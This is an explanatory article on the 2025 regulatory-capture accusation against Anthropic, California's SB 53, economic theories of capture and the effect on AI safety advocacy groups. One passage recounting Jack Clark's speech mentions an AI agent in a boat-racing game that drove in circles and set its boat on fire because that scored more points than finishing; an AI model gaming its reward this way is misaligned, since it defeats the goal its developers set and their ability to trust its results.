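# How the 2025 regulatory-capture charge against Anthropic affected AI safety advocacy coalitions

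## The October 2025 accusation and the groups it touched

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules or regulators to serve a regulated firm at the public's expense. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its executives often warn in public that such models could become dangerous, and Sacks claimed that these warnings served to win rules that favour the company. By August 2026 he had left the White House post but was still making the charge on the podcast he co-hosts, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

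The charge also implicated people outside Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, California had enacted SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, as had about fifty other organisations, including AI safety nonprofits, labour unions and parents' groups. If the law was one company's scheme, those supporters had been working for that company, knowingly or not. The nonprofits, legislators and allied groups that campaign together for laws on the risks of advanced AI (a safety advocacy coalition) now had to decide what, if anything, to say about Anthropic.

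### The fight over state AI laws

American states had been legislating on AI faster than Congress. Reason, in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, counted nearly 100 state AI laws in the summer of 2025 and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending. The Trump administration wanted preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter. It argued that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation. To achieve this, Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into that year's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Sacks backed the moratorium, and it was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, as Bloomberg reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

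Anthropic worked against the moratorium. At the end of May 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company was lobbying members of Congress to vote no, and that White House staff were angry about this and resented its hiring of former Biden officials. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument". He granted that a patchwork of state laws could be a burden, but he objected to removing them with nothing to replace them and proposed a federal transparency standard that could then supersede them, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

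On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, which Anthropic and many others had opposed. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with think tanks from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.

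With the moratorium gone, California could go ahead with its own AI legislation. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability and hire outside auditors. Fines for serious harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Wiener based SB 53 on that report.

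SB 53 requires companies to disclose their own safety standards and follow them, but it doesn't set a standard that models must meet. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a developer's duties depend on its size. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and a "large" one also has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also report on each new frontier model when they release it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier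 developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

Some of those numbers came from amendments made on 5 September, which raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Three days later Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill. It was the only major AI company to support it publicly. OpenAI commented only after the bill had passed, saying it could "live with it", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

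### The essay, the post and the reply

Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, co-founded Anthropic and was its head of policy. He gave a speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on 13 October as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In it, he compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child finds a pile of clothes when the light comes on, but Clark argued that with AI the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature", while some people spend large sums to persuade everyone that it is only a tool.

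He said he was afraid for three reasons. Anthropic's newest model showed more signs of noticing its own situation than earlier ones. AI systems were beginning to write parts of the code for their successors. And training could still go wrong as he had seen at OpenAI in 2016, when a program learning to play a boat-racing game drove its boat in circles and set it on fire because that scored more points than finishing the race.

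The policy part of the essay is short and names no bill. Clark wanted AI companies to listen more to groups such as labour organizations and religious leaders, and he told the public to "force us" to publish data on employment, mental health and misaligned systems. He also said that a public crisis gives policymakers cover for more ambitious measures. A suspicious reader could find grounds for Sacks's charge here, since a company was alarming the public and asking for regulation in the same speech, although the regulation it asked for was disclosure by companies like itself.

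Sacks replied on X the next day. He claimed that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture and that it was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The second claim concerns the coalition more directly because it attributes to Anthropic bills that other people wrote and sponsored.

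Clark did not attack Sacks in return. *AI #138 Part 2*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that is fiercely hostile to Sacks, reproduces a thread in which Clark wrote that working with startups had taught Anthropic the value of simple rules with a threshold to protect small firms. He compared transparency to the label on food or medicine and said that the federal government was the best body to require it. He said Anthropic had supported SB 53 because it was light and would produce evidence for later federal rules. He ended by offering to work with Sacks. He told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing" and that Anthropic and the administration agreed in many areas.

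Within days, Sacks added partisanship to his original accusation of commercial self-interest. He accused Anthropic of having positioned itself "consistently as a foe of the Trump administration", as Axios reported in *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025). On 20 October, after the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman had praised the company, Sacks wrote that its real agenda was to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. The accusation of partisanship was arguably more awkward for a coalition that needed Republican votes. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had meanwhile criticised AI safety organisations in general.

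Anthropic formally responded on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, in which Amodei (2025) stressed how much the company and the administration had in common, starting with a $200 million defence agreement. He defended Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and noted that the company had proposed an early version of the bill's exemption for smaller companies. He named none of the nonprofits that had campaigned for the bill, which left them to answer the accusation themselves.

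### Who was in the coalition, and how close they were to Anthropic

Seven organisations and two legislators matter most for what followed.

| Group or legislator | Who they are | Link to Anthropic before the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Nonprofit that began as a youth movement and campaigns for AI laws | Co-sponsored SB 53, which Anthropic later endorsed |
| The Midas Project | Small watchdog that checks whether AI companies keep their safety promises | Supported SB 53; no other known tie |
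| Alliance for Secure AI | Washington nonprofit that warns the public about advanced AI | No known tie |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Washington advocacy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson | Opposed the moratorium, as Anthropic did; no other known tie |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | San Francisco research and advocacy nonprofit led by Dan Hendrycks | Its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, which Anthropic wanted weakened |
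| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training | Supported SB 53; its co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 |
| PauseAI | Grassroots movement for a halt to training the most powerful models | No known tie; its central demand would stop Anthropic's main work |
| Scott Wiener | Democratic state senator in California, author of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and commended him by name |
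| Alex Bores | Democratic member of the New York Assembly, author of the RAISE Act | No known endorsement of his bill by Anthropic |

"No known tie" is a weak finding. The best public record is the list of registered supporters of SB 53, which does not name the Alliance, ARI, CAIS or PauseAI. An organisation absent from such a list can still share donors or staff with a company, or have regular phone calls with it.

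Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, so it and the bill's sponsors had been publicly on the same side for only about five weeks when Sacks posted. The sponsors (Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action) had been campaigning for the bill long before Anthropic joined them, and the state senate passed an earlier version 37–0 in May. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) lists FLI and The Midas Project among the bill's supporters as of 9 September, but not yet Anthropic.

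Some of these groups had been at odds with Anthropic the year before. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* describes the company as an opponent of SB 1047. In thezvi's account, Anthropic pushed to cut the bill back, became mildly positive after getting its changes, and never endorsed it. If either account is right, Wiener, Encode and CAIS had reason to remember Anthropic as a difficult partner.

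Bores's RAISE Act had passed both houses of the New York legislature and was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision. It was stricter than SB 53 in places, requiring incidents to be reported within 72 hours and setting fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the wave of state bills that included RAISE, but SB 53 was the only state bill thezvi could remember the company endorsing outright.

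### Four responses, and when to put them down to the charge

A group in this position could respond in one of four ways, or in several in turn. It could defend Anthropic by publicly rejecting the charge on the company's behalf, vouching for its sincerity, conduct or policies. A campaigner who defends only SB 53, or only their own independence, does not count as defending Anthropic. The group could also publicly distance itself from the company, or stay publicly silent about the charge. Finally, it could change its message, asking for different things or arguing differently than in its earlier statements.

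These responses can be attributed to Sacks's charge only if they came after 14 October 2025, and the sooner they came, the fewer other events could explain them. A statement that names Sacks or answers his accusation is good evidence of a link. Without one, the evidence usually shows only that the change followed the charge. The actor also must not have held the same position before the charge. In September, *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in CAIS's AI Safety Newsletter, was already calling SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, so a later complaint from CAIS that transparency laws are too weak would not be an effect of the charge. PauseAI was hostile to all frontier labs even before that.

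Ruling out other causes is the hardest check, because these groups faced several other pressures at the time. OpenAI had sent subpoenas to several of the same nonprofits, and Encode made its subpoena public only days before Sacks's post. Technology firms had put more than $100 million into political committees for the 2026 midterm elections. The push for preemption continued after the Senate vote. Any of these could make a small nonprofit more cautious or more combative, even if Sacks had said nothing.

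The White House's coolness towards Anthropic appears to predate the October accusation. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, wrote that the frustration had been building for months, and Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, described the episode as a cold war coming into public view. Amodei had been absent from Trump's dinner for technology executives in September, and Anthropic had reportedly refused federal law enforcement agencies that wanted to use its models for surveillance, as Quartz noted in *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. If a Republican office stopped taking calls from Anthropic's allies in November 2025, it might have been reacting to any of these tensions, not necessarily to the accusation.

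The test probably misses some real effects. An advocate who dropped an ally out of fear has little reason to admit it. Small nonprofits also don't comment on most news about AI companies. Unless someone involved later explained it, a group's silence in October 2025 could reflect fear of Sacks, dislike of Anthropic or a lack of time.

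## What regulatory capture means and how well the charge fits Anthropic

Sacks took the term "regulatory capture" from economics, where its meaning is narrower than on X. In economics, a company can lobby hard, get the law it wanted and make money from it without that counting as capture.

### What counts as capture

Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit, contrary to the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Readers have nonetheless associated it with him ever since.

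Stigler argued that a powerful industry would ask the state for rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while rules can keep new firms out. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since it was created in 1938. Industries also want the state to suppress substitutes, as butter producers wanted with margarine. Voters rarely stop this because they can't vote on each rule separately and have to leave the details to their representatives.

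Stigler inferred the purpose of a rule from its effects. If a rule benefited an industry, that was probably what it was for. Two Harvard scholars, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture far too easy to find, since almost any rule leaves somebody better off. On their definition, capture happens when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Someone who alleges capture therefore has to do three things:

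1. Give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Neither a motive nor a benefit is enough on its own to show capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that this strict standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are the more common mistake.

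This definition separates capture from ordinary lobbying and sincere advocacy. In ordinary lobbying, a firm asks for a rule that suits it, which may or may not also suit the public. In sincere advocacy, a firm believes a rule is good for everyone and also happens to gain from it. Neither is capture unless the rule ends up serving the firm at the public's expense, and for Carpenter and Moss the firm must have knowingly pushed it that way. Because Sacks accused Anthropic of running a strategy, he has to show intent, but not that the strategy had already succeeded.

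Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced. Under weak capture, the industry's influence has made the rule worse, but the rule is still better than none. Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases where firms get regulation weakened below what the public interest requires.

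### Bootleggers and Baptists

The version of the theory most often applied to AI comes from the economist Bruce Yandle, who proposed it while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle 1983) uses the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because legal bars are their competition. The bootleggers profit from the respectable public argument that the Baptists make.

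The details of a law show whose interests it serves. A bootlegger wants the law to ban Sunday sales but still allow Sunday drinking. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle (1999) gave the example of the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because plants could no longer avoid the cost of scrubbers by buying cleaner coal from western producers. Yandle listed some clues to such an alliance, including exemptions for existing plants, stricter standards for new ones, and rules that require a particular technology instead of a result.

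The two groups don't have to conspire or even like each other. R Street, a free-market think tank, notes that these alliances "need not be cynical".

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI startups, brought the model into the AI debate. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) describes the Baptists of AI as sincere believers and the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved AI companies from startups and open-source software. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up the banks that were "too big to fail". He said the big banks co-opted the law and then grew much larger.

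This argument is hard for a nonprofit to rebut. It holds that sincere staff are helping to disguise somebody else's scheme, and Andreessen says those who earn a salary for warning about AI are probably bootleggers themselves. Earning a salary is too loose a test to be useful, since it covers nearly everyone who does advocacy for a living, including anyone a venture capital firm pays to argue against regulation. Andreessen did concede that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer.

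Anthropic is an unusual bootlegger in Yandle's sense, because his bootleggers stay out of sight and let the Baptists make the moral case, while Anthropic's executives make that case more than almost anyone. But Yandle has also allowed that one company can play both parts. In 2024 he applied his theory to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for an agency to license AI systems. Yandle wrote in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism* that Altman's appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but that it also made him a potential bootlegger, because a company that helps write the standards gets a head start on meeting them. That argument is probably the fairest way to state the suspicion about Anthropic, though it leaves open what the company asked for.

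### Who was behind the state bills

Sacks's charge holds only if Anthropic is driving the state bills, its fear is feigned or at least strategic, the rules it backs burden its rivals more than itself, and those rules leave the public worse off.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for the wave of state AI bills is the easiest to check, and the evidence for it is weak. Nearly 1,000 AI proposals were pending in the states that summer, and Anthropic is known to have endorsed one outright. According to thezvi, who is not neutral, the company had nothing to do with the origin of these bills and would oppose the vast majority if asked. Gizmodo also found little evidence that Anthropic was the reason states were adopting AI protections. It reported that the company spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter. However, OpenAI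 had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025.

Sacks could have defended the smaller claim that Anthropic helped keep the states free to legislate and had some influence on the text of SB 53, though neither fact shows that it created the movement. Anthropic fought the moratorium, which would have stopped most of these bills. So did many others, including nearly the whole Senate in the end. By its own account, Anthropic also proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller firms.

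By March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to a political committee that favours AI regulation, as MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, noted. Because the money came later, it can't support the accusation Sacks made in October 2025, but it does make Anthropic a larger force in AI politics than it was then.

### Whether the fear was real

"Fear-mongering" could mean that Anthropic's leaders don't believe their own warnings, that they exaggerate them, or that they believe them and also use them to get laws passed.

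There is very little evidence that Clark and Amodei are pretending to worry about AI safety. Albergotti, who has covered technology companies for years, judged that they "aren't faking it". Some of Anthropic's harsher critics agree, including Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti cites. Shapira accepts that people inside the company are genuinely worried but still calls it hypocritical. He thinks Anthropic benefits from framing safety as a problem and that its building AI makes it acceptable for anyone else to do so. These are only judgements about sincerity, but Shapira's counts for more than a friend's would because he had no wish to flatter the company.

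Overstating the dangers of AI is different from regulatory capture. In September 2026 Sacks suggested that fears about AI were overblown and were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). Whether or not he is right, that is a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. If Anthropic overestimates the danger, its mistake is not evidence of a regulatory-capture scheme.

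The remaining possibility, that the fear is real and also serves a political purpose, is almost certainly true. Clark's speech openly called for public pressure on AI companies. Every campaign works this way, including those for food labels and seat belts. Using fear like this is regulatory capture only if the resulting rules benefit Anthropic at other people's expense.

### Who pays for SB 53

SB 53 is the best test of the charge because it is the law Anthropic had endorsed when Sacks posted. A few examples show how its two thresholds, for computing power and revenue, work in practice.

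A startup with twenty employees that sells a legal research tool built on another company's model has no obligations under SB 53, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The same is true of a startup that trains its own model with 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the law's threshold of 10^26.

Suppose the second startup raises a lot of money, trains a model above the threshold and earns $30 million a year. It must now report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't have to publish a risk framework or send the state regular risk summaries until its annual revenue passes $500 million.

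Anthropic was far above both thresholds and has to meet all of the requirements. According to Fortune, its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025, which implies about $9 billion a year then.

In Stigler's account, captured regulators stopped new firms from getting started. Under SB 53, a new firm doesn't need anyone's permission to start, and the heaviest duties apply only once it has become a large business. Yandle looked for rules that were easy on established producers and hard on newcomers. SB 53 does roughly the opposite, which is further evidence against capture.

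An exemption for small firms is weaker evidence against capture than it seems, because it can be a concession made to get a rule passed. Stigler observed that small firms tend to do well in political bargaining even when an industry gets its way. When the federal government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Stigler estimated that the quotas still cost American consumers billions of dollars a year.

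SB 53 also places a heavier burden, relative to revenue, on a company just above its $500 million threshold than on Anthropic. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue, but was about 0.01% of Anthropic's at the end of 2025. Staff costs also take a larger share of the smaller company's revenue, because a company with twenty times the revenue doesn't need twenty times as many people to write a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been publishing frameworks since 2023, so they had already done much of the work. If SB 53 gives Anthropic an advantage over anyone, it is over a fast-growing rival that has just reached the threshold and has never written a framework.

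That advantage is probably small. The law lets companies write their own standards, and a $1 million fine is unlikely to determine which companies survive in this industry. Other large companies didn't treat the law as an attack on them. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI said it was "pleased" with SB 53 and that Meta called it a step in the right direction. Gizmodo advises skepticism about OpenAI's warmth, given how the company had treated some of the bill's advocates.

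The September amendments to the bill raised the revenue threshold, which freed mid-sized developers from the heaviest duties, and Anthropic endorsed the bill only after that. A company that wanted to load costs onto smaller competitors should have liked the bill less after that change. But the same amendments also cut the maximum fine and dropped the independent audits, which made the law cheaper for Anthropic too. There is no public evidence of whether the company asked for either change.

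### What Anthropic did about SB 1047

If Anthropic wanted regulation to keep competitors out, SB 1047 gave it a better chance in 2024. Under that bill, a company that had spent $200 million on the computing power to train a model would have risked a fine of up to $20 million for a first case of serious harm and up to $60 million after that, plus the cost of outside audits.

Anthropic asked California to weaken this bill and never endorsed it. thezvi and Gizmodo differ on how hostile the company was to the bill, but neither describes it pushing for tougher rules.

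Across the two bills, Anthropic consistently preferred light rules to heavy ones, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to burden competitors with paperwork. Someone who believes the charge could answer that Anthropic was smaller in 2024 and couldn't yet afford the compliance costs itself. This is possible, and it would explain why the company backed a law the following year, but not why it chose such a mild one.

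The record fits corrosive capture, in which a company weakens regulation, rather better. Anthropic pressed for a weaker safety law in 2024 and endorsed a much weaker one in 2025, which starts to look like capture if the public interest called for something like the original SB 1047. Sacks could hardly make that argument, since he already thought the rules were too strong, but some safety advocates made a version of it in 2026. Their argument needs the same proof as his, including proof that Anthropic knew it was making the law worse for the public. The company could have sincerely thought the stronger bill was badly designed.

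### Whether the public loses

A critic who says a law harms the public needs some idea of what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss mention two common measures and don't choose between them. One is what elected majorities repeatedly vote for. SB 53 does well by that measure, since the state senate passed an earlier version with no votes against. That result is consistent with the polls, which thezvi writes reliably show the public wanting stricter AI rules than he would support himself.

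The other measure is whether the benefits outweigh the costs, and nobody can say much about that. SB 53 produces information about risks that may or may not prove serious, and its benefits depend on whether anyone acts on that information. Its costs to startups are close to zero for now. Sacks said the state bills were "damaging the startup ecosystem", and some of the thousand proposals might well have done so, but he didn't show that SB 53, the one Anthropic had endorsed, would.

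According to thezvi, Sacks had praised SB 53 only the week before as a good candidate for a national framework, which makes his charge harder to defend. It would be strange to want a captured law applied to the whole country. Perhaps he objected to states passing their own versions, with fifty different sets of details. That is a respectable argument for preemption, and Anthropic says it would prefer a federal standard too, but it doesn't support the charge of regulatory capture.

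Proving that SB 53 was a product of capture would not settle what to do about it. If Anthropic's influence had made the law somewhat worse but still better than no law, the capture would be weak, and the sensible response would be to fix the law. Carpenter and Moss complain that people who allege capture tend to jump straight to deregulation, and the 2025 preemption campaign did much the same.

### The charge without the bad faith

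Three weeks after his post, Sacks appeared on a podcast with Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) advertised the episode as exposing a "regulatory capture playbook" at "certain AI companies". His argument changed on 27 March 2026, on the All-In podcast, which he co-hosts. He said that Anthropic wanted a system in which companies would need Washington's permission to release models or sell AI chips abroad. He allowed that its reasons might be ideological but, in remarks that MRC Free Speech America quotes, still called this "a form of regulatory capture" because such rules create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome".

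This is a much better argument than the one he made in October, because it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives and the economics behind it are sound. A rule can protect the public and also shield big companies from competition, whatever its supporters intended. The blog Conversable Economist (2022) describes how Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, came to a similar view of useful safety rules. Proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug works is expensive, and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. Dodd-Frank made banks safer but also drove many smaller banks out of business.

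Applied to Anthropic's record, the argument would run roughly as follows. The company sincerely fears AI and supports a light disclosure law, hoping, as Clark said of SB 53, that it will produce evidence for federal rules. Those rules turn out to be heavier, and a new agency has to approve each new model through a slow and expensive process. The market is then closed to all but the few companies that can afford to compete, including Anthropic, even though nobody lied.

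How worrying this is depends on which rules one has in mind. Sacks's complaints during 2026 were about several different ones:

- In July he turned to open models, which anyone can download and modify. He said that labelling Chinese ones as tainted by stolen intellectual property would put "a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". ChinaTechNews's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports his example of the coding startup Cursor, which had built on a Chinese model. This is Stigler's butter and margarine again, and if Anthropic did seek such a label, its commercial interest would be plain.
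- In August he said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval while China moved ahead.
- In September he offered an alternative. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he wanted product liability to discipline AI companies, with no approval regime. Yandle would probably see the sense in this. He argued in 1999 that industries can build cartels around federal standards but not around lawsuits, because judges are too unpredictable.
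- In October he attacked a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. It would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The October complaint is the most precise of these, and compute thresholds do have the weakness it describes. Computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more companies every year unless lawmakers update it or add a revenue test. Sacks also said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. That argument, which he could win, is about which companies the bill should cover and is much milder than accusing Anthropic of a plot.

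Sacks made his "DMV" remark in August in reply to a post on X by Amodei, who was responding to criticism from the investor Gavin Baker on the All-In podcast. Fortune reports that Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that he cited the exemptions in the regulations it had supported. He wrote that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of". His description is accurate for SB 53, but it applies less well to a mid-sized company that is too big for the exemption and too small to have a compliance department.

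In his Fortune article, Jeremy Kahn accepted that regulation favours big firms a little, but asked whether this matters much. He gave the example of food safety rules, which restaurant chains find easier to follow than family restaurants do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and most people are glad that somebody inspects the kitchens. The comparison makes regulation look somewhat better than it should, because training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, and there would never have been thousands of frontier labs even without regulation. But it shows that rules can be worth having even if they raise the cost of entry. Deciding whether they are means estimating how much safety they add.

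Whether to call this capture depends partly on the definition. Stigler might have, since he cared about who gains from a rule. Carpenter and Moss would not, because nobody has knowingly turned the rules against the public. By March 2026, Sacks had moved towards Stigler's view, and in doing so he gave up the claim of fraud. That claim had done the most damage to Anthropic's allies, because it made them accomplices rather than people who may have been wrong to support a sincerely meant rule with bad side effects.

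### Picking a fight with the White House

The most common reply to Sacks was that Anthropic's behaviour would be a very strange way to pursue capture. A company that wants to control its regulator normally tries to stay on good terms with the government. Anthropic had antagonised the president's staff, and Sacks himself was the president's AI adviser. thezvi called the idea of a capture strategy that directly opposes the White House "utterly laughable".

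This is partly right, though the argument is weaker than thezvi thinks. Legislatures can be captured as well as agencies, and a company without allies in the federal government might reasonably turn to California's. A California law reaches every large AI developer that does business there, so it can work much like a national one. Sacks made a similar point when he accused Anthropic of bringing in regulation through Democratic states. The reply does show that the alleged strategy was risky for Anthropic, which could have lost federal contracts and the goodwill of an administration with three years left in office. The law it got in return exempted it from none of the duties imposed on its rivals.

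Others turned the accusation on Sacks. Gizmodo pointed out that he was a venture capitalist making AI policy, and that an AI startup selling to federal contractors had advertised his White House job when his firm led its $22 million funding round. Carpenter and Moss, writing a decade earlier, had described federal preemption of state law as a favourite way to deregulate under George W. Bush. In the mortgage market, two federal agencies had overridden state lending laws for the banks they supervised. By that reasoning, the moratorium that Microsoft and Meta had wanted could be an attempt at corrosive capture. But this charge also rests on motive, and it needs the same proof of intent as the one Sacks made. The companies stood to gain, but they may also have believed that fifty sets of rules would hurt everyone.

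## How the charge was extended to nonprofits and legislators

Sacks's October post named only Anthropic, but by blaming it for the wave of state bills, he also implicated the people who wrote and sponsored them. Three days later, Albergotti interpreted the core claim as being that the whole "AI safety" conversation was one company's commercial tactic. By then, another White House official had attacked the AI safety movement directly.

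### Krishnan and the "AI safety industrial complex"

Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner at a16z who became senior policy adviser on AI at the White House, extended the charge the week Sacks made it. He shared one of Sacks's posts on X and added a long criticism of his own. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he described an "AI safety industrial complex" that was using its influence in California to "sneak in" AI laws for the whole country. He also said that the safety lobby and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and funds much AI safety work, were traditional allies of the left and angry about losing influence.

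Sacks had accused a company with revenue at stake. Krishnan was accusing a set of organisations with a shared ideology. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he granted that these organisations employed smart people, some of them his friends, who did good technical work. But he thought they filtered evidence to suit their beliefs, and he put several questions to them:

- How many of their employees have a p(doom), meaning an estimated probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity, below 10%?
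- Why does most of the money for forecasting AI progress come from organisations such as Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, and not from a broader base?
- How often do they talk to people who use or sell AI in ordinary life?
- How often do they engage with critics? He named Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who see AI as a "normal technology", and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the movement's funding.

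None of these questions is about Anthropic, and thezvi noticed that Krishnan's history hardly mentioned the company either. A safety group could answer all of them badly without taking part in regulatory capture. If everyone on its staff expects catastrophe, for example, its policy advice may well suffer from groupthink without earning any company money.

The questions got more thoughtful answers than Sacks's post had. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, said the post had irked him but contained good points. He agreed that parts of the field had relied too heavily on very short timelines and very high estimates of the risk of doom. He also said that forecasters had probably not always drawn on a wide enough range of expertise, and that Narayanan and Kapoor's work deserved engagement. He accepted that the movement had lobbied and influenced the previous administration, perhaps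 too much. He partly sympathized with Krishnan on open models, since he didn't know at what point a model becomes too powerful to release.

He conceded points about how the movement thinks and whom it listens to, but none of them supported the claim that the movement worked for Anthropic. He did not concede that Clark's speech was deliberate scaremongering, that safety advocates were upset about losing power, or that the dispute was between left and right.

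thezvi conceded less. He considers 10% an exceptionally low figure, because he finds it absurd to be nearly certain that creating minds more capable than ours will turn out well. He said that a few funders pay for most forecasting because nobody else wants to. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given $863,143 to Narayanan, one of the sceptics on Krishnan's list, to develop a benchmark. One grant doesn't show how the funder spends the rest of its money, but it is hard to square with the idea that it pays only people who agree with it.

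### From a company to its donors

In November Sacks greatly broadened the accusation, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it, Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. He relied on Weiss-Blatt, who documents hundreds of groups and traces much of their money to a few donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who is behind Open Philanthropy; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Weiss-Blatt says the movement is top-down, not grassroots.

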